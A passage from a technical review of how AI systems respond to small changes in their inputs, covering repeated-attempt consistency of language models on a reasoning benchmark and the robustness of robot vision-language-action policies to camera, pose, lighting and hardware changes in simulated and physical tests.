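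Each model attempted every task six times. From these attempts, Kelly and colleagues estimated the chance that four randomly chosen attempts at a task would all be correct. If a model got five of the six right, the estimate is 1/3, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four attempts leave out the wrong one. They multiplied the estimates for the four tasks in a family to get the chance that all 16 attempts are correct. A model that makes one error in the 24 attempts at a family is therefore 96% accurate on that family but scores only 1/3 on the stricter measure.

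The table gives the results for some of the models at their highest setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The last column gives the stricter measure at the low setting.

| Model | Single attempt | All 16 attempts | All 16 attempts, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 63.1% |
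| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 67.6% | 35.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 8.4% |

Small error rates compound quickly over repeated attempts. If a model has a 0.99 probability of getting each attempt right, independently of the others, its probability of getting all 16 right is 0.99^16, or 0.85. At 97.8% per attempt, that probability would be only 0.70. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% because its errors were not independent. It got a few tasks wrong nearly every time, and this concentration meant that fewer families contained an error.

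These errors hardly spread to the other tasks in the same family. On average, GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.5% chance of getting all four attempts at a task right. If failures on the four tasks in a family were unrelated, it would get all 16 attempts right in about 0.975^4, or 90.4%, of families, which is close to the actual 92.4%. For the 12 best models, the actual figure was between 1.9 and 7.8 percentage points higher than the figure calculated this way. In most families where one of these models made any error, all of its errors were on a single task.

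A model that couldn't count would fail all four tasks in a counting family, so the results point to isolated failures rather than missing skills. A slight change to a task could turn GPT-6.2 Astra's reliable success into reliable failure. Random variation between attempts can't explain this, because the model rarely gave both right and wrong answers to the same task.

However, different models often fail the same task, so the failures are not accidents of each model's training. In one family of four spatial reasoning tasks, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it were wrong. The other three versions together had 11 wrong attempts. Adversarial examples similarly transfer between image classifiers. Some versions may be harder for current models in ways their writers couldn't see, in which case the four tasks are less similar than they look.

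#### How the tasks were chosen

Kelly and colleagues kept a task only if at least one model from a small panel had failed it at least once. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions, where the failure rate is probably much lower. Most of the 18 models came out after the tasks were written, so the tasks weren't chosen for being hard for those particular models. The selection may also weaken the link between tasks in a family, since at least one model had to fail each version, possibly for a reason specific to that version.

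Four people each tried the original task in every family. Their accuracy was 90.8%, lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's on a single attempt. Nobody tested people on the other three versions or asked them to repeat a task, so there is no human figure to compare with the 92.4%.

### Does reasoning remove the jumps?

Romanou and colleagues found that asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step helped it only a little with prompts that contained typos, missing words or extra spaces. Reasoning raised its accuracy on the original prompts from 92.0% to 93.0% and reduced the loss from altered prompts from 2.79 to 2.38 percentage points. The altered prompts increased the number of errors by about a third with or without reasoning. A second model graded the reasoning and gave it slightly lower marks when the prompt was altered.

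Higher effort helped the newer models in Humanity's First Exam much more. It raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score for getting all 16 attempts right by 18 points, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 32. Even at low effort, the models got at least one attempt right in nearly every family, so the extra reasoning mainly made them more consistent at tasks they could already do. Gemini 4 Neon didn't benefit, but it was already consistent at low effort.

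The benefit depended strongly on the kind of task. For Gemini 4 Carbon, higher effort raised the score from 55% to 97.5% on tasks that involve calculating or following rules, but only from 67% to 70% on those that involve looking at a picture. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, such as miscounting objects. A model can check a calculation by working through it again, but more reasoning won't help much if it misread the picture.

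These results are compatible with the experiments on rounding, in which the models that reasoned at length varied most. Those experiments compared different models, and longer reasoning can either increase or reduce variation. It gives a model more chances to diverge in its wording, but also more chances to correct a slip before it answers. Many chains of reasoning can reach the right answer when an easy task has only one, but a different chain may lead to a different answer on competition problems near the limit of what a small model can do.

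Some of the remaining errors come from too little sensitivity. In 8% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one it was asked, or accepted a false premise. For instance, it gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after someone had changed the condition that the answer depends on. Image classifiers with excessive invariance make the same kind of mistake, and training a model to ignore small changes in wording could make it more common.

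GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 attempts right about 97% of the time on the text-only families and about 89% of the time on those that include images. So the best current model, reasoning at full effort, makes few jumps on simple text tasks, even ones chosen because other models had failed them. Nobody has yet published a test of such a model on prompts with the typos and stray characters that caused problems for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

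## How robots and game-playing agents respond to small changes in their surroundings

Each movement a robot makes changes what its cameras record next, just as each word a language model picks changes the text it has to continue. If a prediction leaves the robot's arm a millimetre out of place, the next prediction starts from that position. The robot may then correct the error or add to it, so accuracy on single predictions doesn't determine how well it will perform a whole task.

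### How errors grow or shrink in a closed loop

Suppose two runs of the same robot begin almost identically, and each step multiplies the difference between them by K. After n steps the difference is K^n times its original size. Over 50 steps, that is a factor of 117 if K = 1.1 and a factor of 0.005 if K = 0.9.

A robot also makes new errors as it goes. If each step adds an error of at most Δ, the total after n steps is at most

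Δ · (1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1)).

| K | A single 1 mm error, 50 steps later | A new 1 mm error at each of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 mm | 9.9 mm |
| 1 | 1 mm | 50 mm |
| 1.1 | 117 mm | 1,164 mm |

K depends on the physics and on the policy, which is the learned function that turns observations into actions. Suppose an arm is x millimetres to the right of a cup, and the policy moves it left by 0.1x. The remaining distance is 0.9x, so K = 0.9. A badly trained policy that moved the arm right by 0.1x would give K = 1.1. Both policies have a Lipschitz constant of 0.1, so we can't tell from the constant whether errors will shrink or grow. If we know only the constant, the best limit we can prove is K ≤ 1.1. Layer-by-layer bounds on networks are loose for much the same reason.

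Making the policy smoother can make it worse at correcting errors. A policy that makes the same movement whatever it observes has a constant of zero, but it never corrects the error, so K = 1. A policy that moves the arm left by the full x has a constant of 1 and removes the error in one step. With a constant of 2.1, the arm overshoots and ends up 1.1x away on the other side. The best constant depends on how far the arm actually moves in response to each command.

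### Predicting several steps ahead

Some agents plan their actions with a dynamics model, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and a proposed action. To look several steps ahead, the agent feeds each prediction back into the model. In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) prove an upper limit on the error of these multi-step predictions.

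They allow transitions to be random, so the model and the world each give a distribution over next states. The one-step error is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, the measure used earlier to bound the effect of distribution shift. If this error is at most Δ for every state and action, the error after n steps is at most the sum above, where K is now the smaller of the model's and the world's Lipschitz constants.

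The proof splits the error at each step into two parts. One part is the error already in the state, which the model multiplies by at most its constant. The other is a new error of at most Δ. The same argument works with the constant of the world's dynamics in place of the model's, so the bound can use whichever is smaller. The bound is exact for some linear systems without randomness.

When K = 1, the error grows in proportion to n, and its sum over n steps grows with n². *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies compounding error that grows with the square of the horizon as a major issue in learning dynamics models, and presents limiting the model's Lipschitz constant as one way to reduce it.

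The theorem assumes a fixed sequence of actions, so it describes an agent that doesn't observe its surroundings as it acts. In the example with the cup, a fixed sequence of movements gives K = 1, because two arms that start a millimetre apart stay a millimetre apart. The policy lowers K to 0.9 by using the arm's current position to choose each movement. Errors in a forecast can therefore be much larger than the errors of a robot that keeps observing and correcting.

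### Contact and thresholds

The bound is of little use when objects touch. In the earlier bouncing-ball example, a 1-centimetre difference in starting height changed the later velocity by 8.8 metres per second. A model with a small Lipschitz constant must be badly wrong about at least one of the two drops, which makes Δ very large. An accurate model needs a constant of about 880, so the bound after three steps is the one-step error multiplied by 1 + 880 + 880², or about 775,000. Small differences have much less effect at most moments in a task than they do during a bounce, but the bound is calculated from the largest effect at every step.

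In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) enlarged the pads on a simulated robot gripper by up to 25%, which takes only 2 millimetres off its 79-millimetre opening. On one task, putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door, no policy they tested succeeded in more than 2 of 22 attempts with enlarged pads. In the runs they examined closely, the gripper still picked up the mug but dropped it on the way.

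Games contain thresholds by design, such as whether a bat hits or misses a ball. In a bat-and-ball game, the ball's direction after a hit may depend on where it strikes the bat. If striking one pixel higher moves the ball's next arrival point by three pixels, then shifting the bat by one pixel at the start would move the arrival point by 3 pixels after the first hit, 9 after the second and 27 after the third, which is more than the length of a 16-pixel bat. An agent that has memorised a winning sequence of moves would then miss the ball, while one that watches the ball and moves to meet it would hardly be affected. Both agents get the same score in the original game, so researchers can only tell which kind training has produced by testing it in a changed game.

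### Robot arms in altered scenes

Most current tests of robot policies use LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks in which an arm moves things such as bowls, mugs and soup tins. The policies are mainly vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction, often along with the arm's reported position, and output movements. Each model starts as a network that already handles images and text, and is then trained to imitate demonstrations.

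Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, altered these tasks in seven ways: moving the camera, changing the arm's starting pose, rewording the instruction, changing the lighting, changing the background, adding image noise, or rearranging the objects. They tested ten policies, all trained without these alterations in mind. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, ran the same tests on newer policies. The table gives success rates for some policies from each study, with the newer ones in the last three rows.

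| Policy | Unaltered | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Background | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 70.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 34.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 77.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 72.3% |
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 70.6% | 75.1% | 96.8% | 95.8% | 86.5% |
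| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 94.9% | 93.7% | 74.9% |
| FastWAM | 96.6% | 44.7% | 72.0% | 94.2% | 66.6% | 79.5% |

The unaltered scores are nearly equal, so they can't be used to predict the differences in the other columns. Changes to camera position and starting pose usually lower scores the most. Both change where things appear relative to the arm, whereas new lighting leaves the geometry mostly unchanged.

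Some of the differences between policies come from whether they use a wrist camera. This camera moves with the arm, so moving the main camera doesn't affect it. OpenVLA-OFT did much worse under camera changes without its wrist camera. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three policies that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of runs. When they blacked out every camera, success rates fell to almost zero.

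Fei and colleagues also tested two changes of layout separately. Adding irrelevant objects lowered success only slightly for several policies, but moving the target object lowered it a lot. The policies may therefore have learned where the target usually is, as well as or instead of what it looks like. If so, they rely on the target staying in place, much as the agent with the memorised moves relied on an unchanged scene.

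### Policies that ignore their instructions

Rewording the instruction lowered performance less than most other changes did, and OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 percentage points. This could mean that the policy can follow many phrasings, or that it hardly uses the instruction. Fei and colleagues ran two further tests to tell which.

Researchers first gave the robot policy OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. It succeeded about as often as with the original instruction on the group of tasks that varies the object to be moved, and its success rate fell significantly only on the group of long tasks with several stages. The researchers then named a different object in the same scene, for instance by changing "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", and changed the definition of success to match. The success rate fell almost to zero, and the policy often still went for the soup.

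A policy can learn to ignore its instructions if each training scene comes with only one instruction, because the picture alone then determines what to do. This is the same excessive invariance found in image classifiers. Changing the words never changes the movement, so the policy is perfectly smooth with respect to the instruction, but it is wrong whenever someone asks for something other than what it learned to do in that scene.

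Policies on a physical arm can make a similar mistake. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained policies to rotate a carrot by 90 degrees and to move a banana back by 5 centimetres. Two existing designs, π0.5 and OTTER, did both almost perfectly but failed when told to rotate the banana. The demonstrations had always paired each object with the same movement. A new design that processes the object's location and the required movement separately usually succeeded when the pairing was swapped.

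The newer policies do respond to wording, though not always correctly. Wang and colleagues tested six policies on paraphrased instructions, and success rates fell from 96.5–98.1% to 51.2–82.2%. A policy that ignored its instructions would have shown no drop, so a test of robustness to wording needs to include instructions that should change the action as well as paraphrases.

### How success falls as the change grows

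A policy's low score in an altered scene isn't evidence of an abrupt change in its behaviour unless we know how much the scene was altered. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore applied each of 22 changes at three strengths. They tested seven policies, with 200 runs at each strength of each change. The policies succeeded in 79% to 97% of unaltered runs and 40% to 63% of altered ones.

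The average hides very different patterns, as the examples in this table show.

| Policy | Change, from mild to strong | Unaltered | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Camera turned by up to 5°, 10°, 15° and shifted | 97.0% | 68.5% | 46.0% | 31.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Actions delayed by 1, 3, 5 steps | 92.5% | 59.0% | 44.0% | 14.5% |
| π0.5 | Camera shaking by up to 0.7°, 2.8°, 8.4° | 97.0% | 72.0% | 63.0% | 23.5% |
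| UniVLA | Motion blur over 5, 9, 15 pixels | 79.0% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1, 2, 3 irrelevant clauses in the instruction | 92.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 1, 3, 5 irrelevant objects in the scene | 97.0% | 75.5% | 82.0% | 93.0% |

Performance declines gradually as the camera is turned. Under camera shake, π0.5 loses about 4 points per degree between 0.7° and 2.8°, and about 7 points per degree between 2.8° and 8.4°. The decline gets steeper at the highest strength, but much less so than the three columns suggest, because the strengths are unevenly spaced.

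UniVLA's response to motion blur and OpenVLA-OFT's response to an irrelevant clause are better candidates for jumps, because even the mildest setting makes almost every run fail. The clause leaves the original instruction in place, so the right action doesn't change. The task also remained possible, since five of the seven policies kept roughly 60% to 73% of their ordinary success with the same clause.

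Something besides the stated change may have affected all the altered runs. Scores drop by about 20 points or more in nearly every mild setting, even when the image is saved at 90% JPEG quality, a change people would struggle to notice. Adding one irrelevant object lowers π0.5's score by 21.5 points, while adding five lowers it by only 4. Chen and colleagues don't explain this. I would put little weight on a 20-point drop between unaltered and mildly altered runs, and more on the differences between strengths of a change and on the near-total failures.

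Cui and colleagues found a much smaller initial drop in performance. They kept the tasks the same and changed only the robot's hardware and set-up, in 11 ways, each at five levels. The table pools the results for all the changes across eight policies and gives the sizes of two changes as examples.

| Level | Main camera twisted by | Arm's base moved by | Success, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0° | 0 cm | 93.2% |
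| 1 | 2° | 1 cm | 91.4% |
| 2 | 5° | 2 cm | 84.5% |
| 3 | 10° | 5 cm | 76.7% |
| 4 | 15° | 10 cm | 59.1% |
| 5 | 25° | 15 cm | 50.9% |

Success falls more steeply at level 4 partly because that level includes a control rate of 5 commands per second, at which only 15.3% of runs succeeded. Without that change, the level's success rate would be about 64%. On average, then, these policies tolerate very small changes and get steadily worse as the changes grow.

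The success rate can fall gradually even when each run changes abruptly. A run either succeeds or fails, so as the camera turns, it first fails at some angle. If that angle differs from run to run, the average falls smoothly. These curves therefore measure how far most runs are from failure, much like the distribution of input margins for a classifier.

### Faults that feedback can and cannot correct

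Some of Cui and colleagues' changes alter what happens after the policy chooses an action, without changing the camera images. The policies had learned to send 20 commands per second. At that rate, the arm completes only about 17% of a requested movement before the next command arrives, so policies learn to command larger movements than they need. At 5 commands per second, the arm completes about 64%.

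Suppose a policy asks for five times the remaining distance. At the usual rate, the arm covers 85% of the distance, so K = 0.15. At the slower rate it covers 320% and ends up 2.2 times as far away on the other side. The same policy, with the same Lipschitz constant, has gone from correcting errors to enlarging them. (Real policies also have a cap on each movement, which stops the error from growing without limit.)

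The interval between observations also matters, because many policies carry out about ten movements from one observation to the next. At the slow rate, OpenVLA-OFT's success was 9.9% of its usual level. Allowing four times as long for the task raised this to 20.6%, but keeping the usual time between observations raised it to 80.3%.

Another fault rotates every commanded movement, as happens when the camera and arm are badly calibrated. With a rotation of 10°, a 20-centimetre movement ends 3.5 centimetres from its target. If the policy outputs a fixed target position, the next movement covers those 3.5 centimetres and ends 0.6 centimetres away. If it outputs a series of relative movements, the errors can add up until the policy receives a new observation. X-VLA, which outputs positions, averaged 96.8% under this fault, compared with 97.6% without it. The other policies tested on all the tasks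 output relative movements and averaged between 46% and 78%. Cui and colleagues caution that X-VLA also differs from the other policies in other ways, such as its training data. X-VLA was among the worst policies when the main camera moved.

The tasks were still possible with the rotated commands. Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations with the opposite rotation added, and these succeeded about as often as the originals.

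Two benchmarks gave conflicting results for errors in the arm's reported position. In LIBERO-MOR, noise of 1 centimetre and 5 degrees lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success from 92.5% to 52%. In LIBERO-RIG, noise of up to 5 centimetres and 8 degrees had no noticeable effect on the same policy, and replacing the reported position with nonsense made no difference on one group of tasks. But when Cui and colleagues added 2 centimetres of noise to the position that the arm's own controller used, success fell from 96% to 47%. The benchmark results may differ because the noise in LIBERO-MOR also affected how the arm moved, although Chen and colleagues describe it as a change to the policy's input.

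### Where the fault lies

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, argue that policies keep most of their skill when the camera changes, and that they fail because of the part of the network that processes images. With the camera in new positions, π0.5 succeeded in 48.5% of runs. They then trained the model on one demonstration per task from the new viewpoint, adjusting only a few parameters.

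The image encoder turns each patch of the picture into a list of 2,048 values. Li and colleagues learned one scaling factor and one shift for each value,

new value = (1 + γ) · old value + β,

and applied them to every patch. These 4,096 numbers raised success to 87.1%. Adjusting 4.7 million numbers inside the encoder raised it to 90.8%, and retraining 467 million numbers throughout the policy gave 90.3%. If the policy had lacked the skill to do the tasks, one demonstration and such a small correction could hardly have supplied it.

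Li and colleagues explain the repair by assuming that the rest of the policy is smooth. If it has a local Lipschitz constant L, then moving the encoder's output from z to z′ changes the action probabilities by at most L · ‖z − z′‖. A correction that brings the encoder's output for the new view close to a familiar one therefore also brings the action probabilities close to the familiar ones. Their theorem measures closeness to the average of all the training outputs, which is odd because a policy whose inputs were all near that average would do nearly the same thing in every scene. The argument works better if we compare the outputs for two views of the same moment.

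This is good evidence that the camera failures are easy to repair, but someone still has to notice the new camera position and record demonstrations from it. The evidence also doesn't explain the failures from new starting poses, which Li and colleagues didn't test. An arm that starts somewhere unfamiliar may need movements that no demonstration contained, and correcting its view of the scene won't teach it those movements.

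Training on altered scenes can help, but mainly with the alterations it covers. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version trained further on the LIBERO-Plus changes. The extra training raised the average success rate with a repositioned camera from 59.0% to 78.7%. On changes that didn't involve the main camera, such as a twisted wrist camera or rotated commands, the two versions differed by at most 2 percentage points.

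#### Which inputs should get the same action

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, tested whether making a policy less sensitive to its input helps. They rendered the same simulated moment from two cameras, trained π0.5 to give the demonstrated action for both views, and then added a penalty for any disagreement between its two outputs. They hid the wrist camera throughout so that the policy could not rely on it.

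| Training | Success, usual camera | Success, altered camera |
|---|---|---|
| Usual camera only | 91.1% | 16.8% |
| Both views | 93.6% | 79.8% |
| Both views, with penalty | 94.2% | 87.2% |
| Penalty applied to unrelated moments | 50.8% | 25.8% |

In the last row, the penalty pushed the policy to give similar outputs for moments that require different actions. That also makes the outputs vary less, but it ruined the policy even with the usual camera. This is strong evidence that whether such a penalty helps depends on how one measures closeness. Two pictures of the same moment can differ in most of their pixels and still need the same action, and training helps when it treats them as close.

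When Huang and colleagues left the more extreme camera positions out of the training pairs, the penalty still improved results for cameras further round the table, at new distances or at new angles of rotation. But it made results worse for a camera raised by 15° when the training pairs went up to only 8°.

### From simulators to physical robots

None of these studies tested the same policy under the same changes both in a simulator and on a physical arm, so it is unknown how closely the percentages would match. The simulated tests also mostly change one thing at a time, whereas a knock to a real robot might move both the camera and the base. A faulty joint sensor would mislead both the policy and the arm's controller, and Cui and colleagues point out that their test of the reported position understates such a fault. Wang and colleagues warn against using simulator scores as evidence that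 a robot is safe to run unsupervised.

On a physical robot, as in the simulator, unfamiliar camera views lowered success and the penalty recovered part of the loss. Huang and colleagues recorded demonstrations of three tasks with three cameras at once, then tested the policies with a single camera. From the familiar positions, the policy trained without the penalty succeeded in 80 of 90 runs and the one trained with it in 79. From three new positions, they succeeded in 48 and 67 of 90 runs, respectively. Li and colleagues also tried their repair on a physical arm and describe consistent success on five tasks, but give no success rates.

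The size of the loss depended heavily on the task. With the penalty, the robot closed a laptop lid in all 30 runs from new camera positions but took headphones off a stand in only 14 of 30. A laptop lid still closes if the arm pushes it a little to one side. Most of the headphone failures happened just before contact, when the new camera position hid the thin headband and a slightly wrong angle of approach made the gripper miss.
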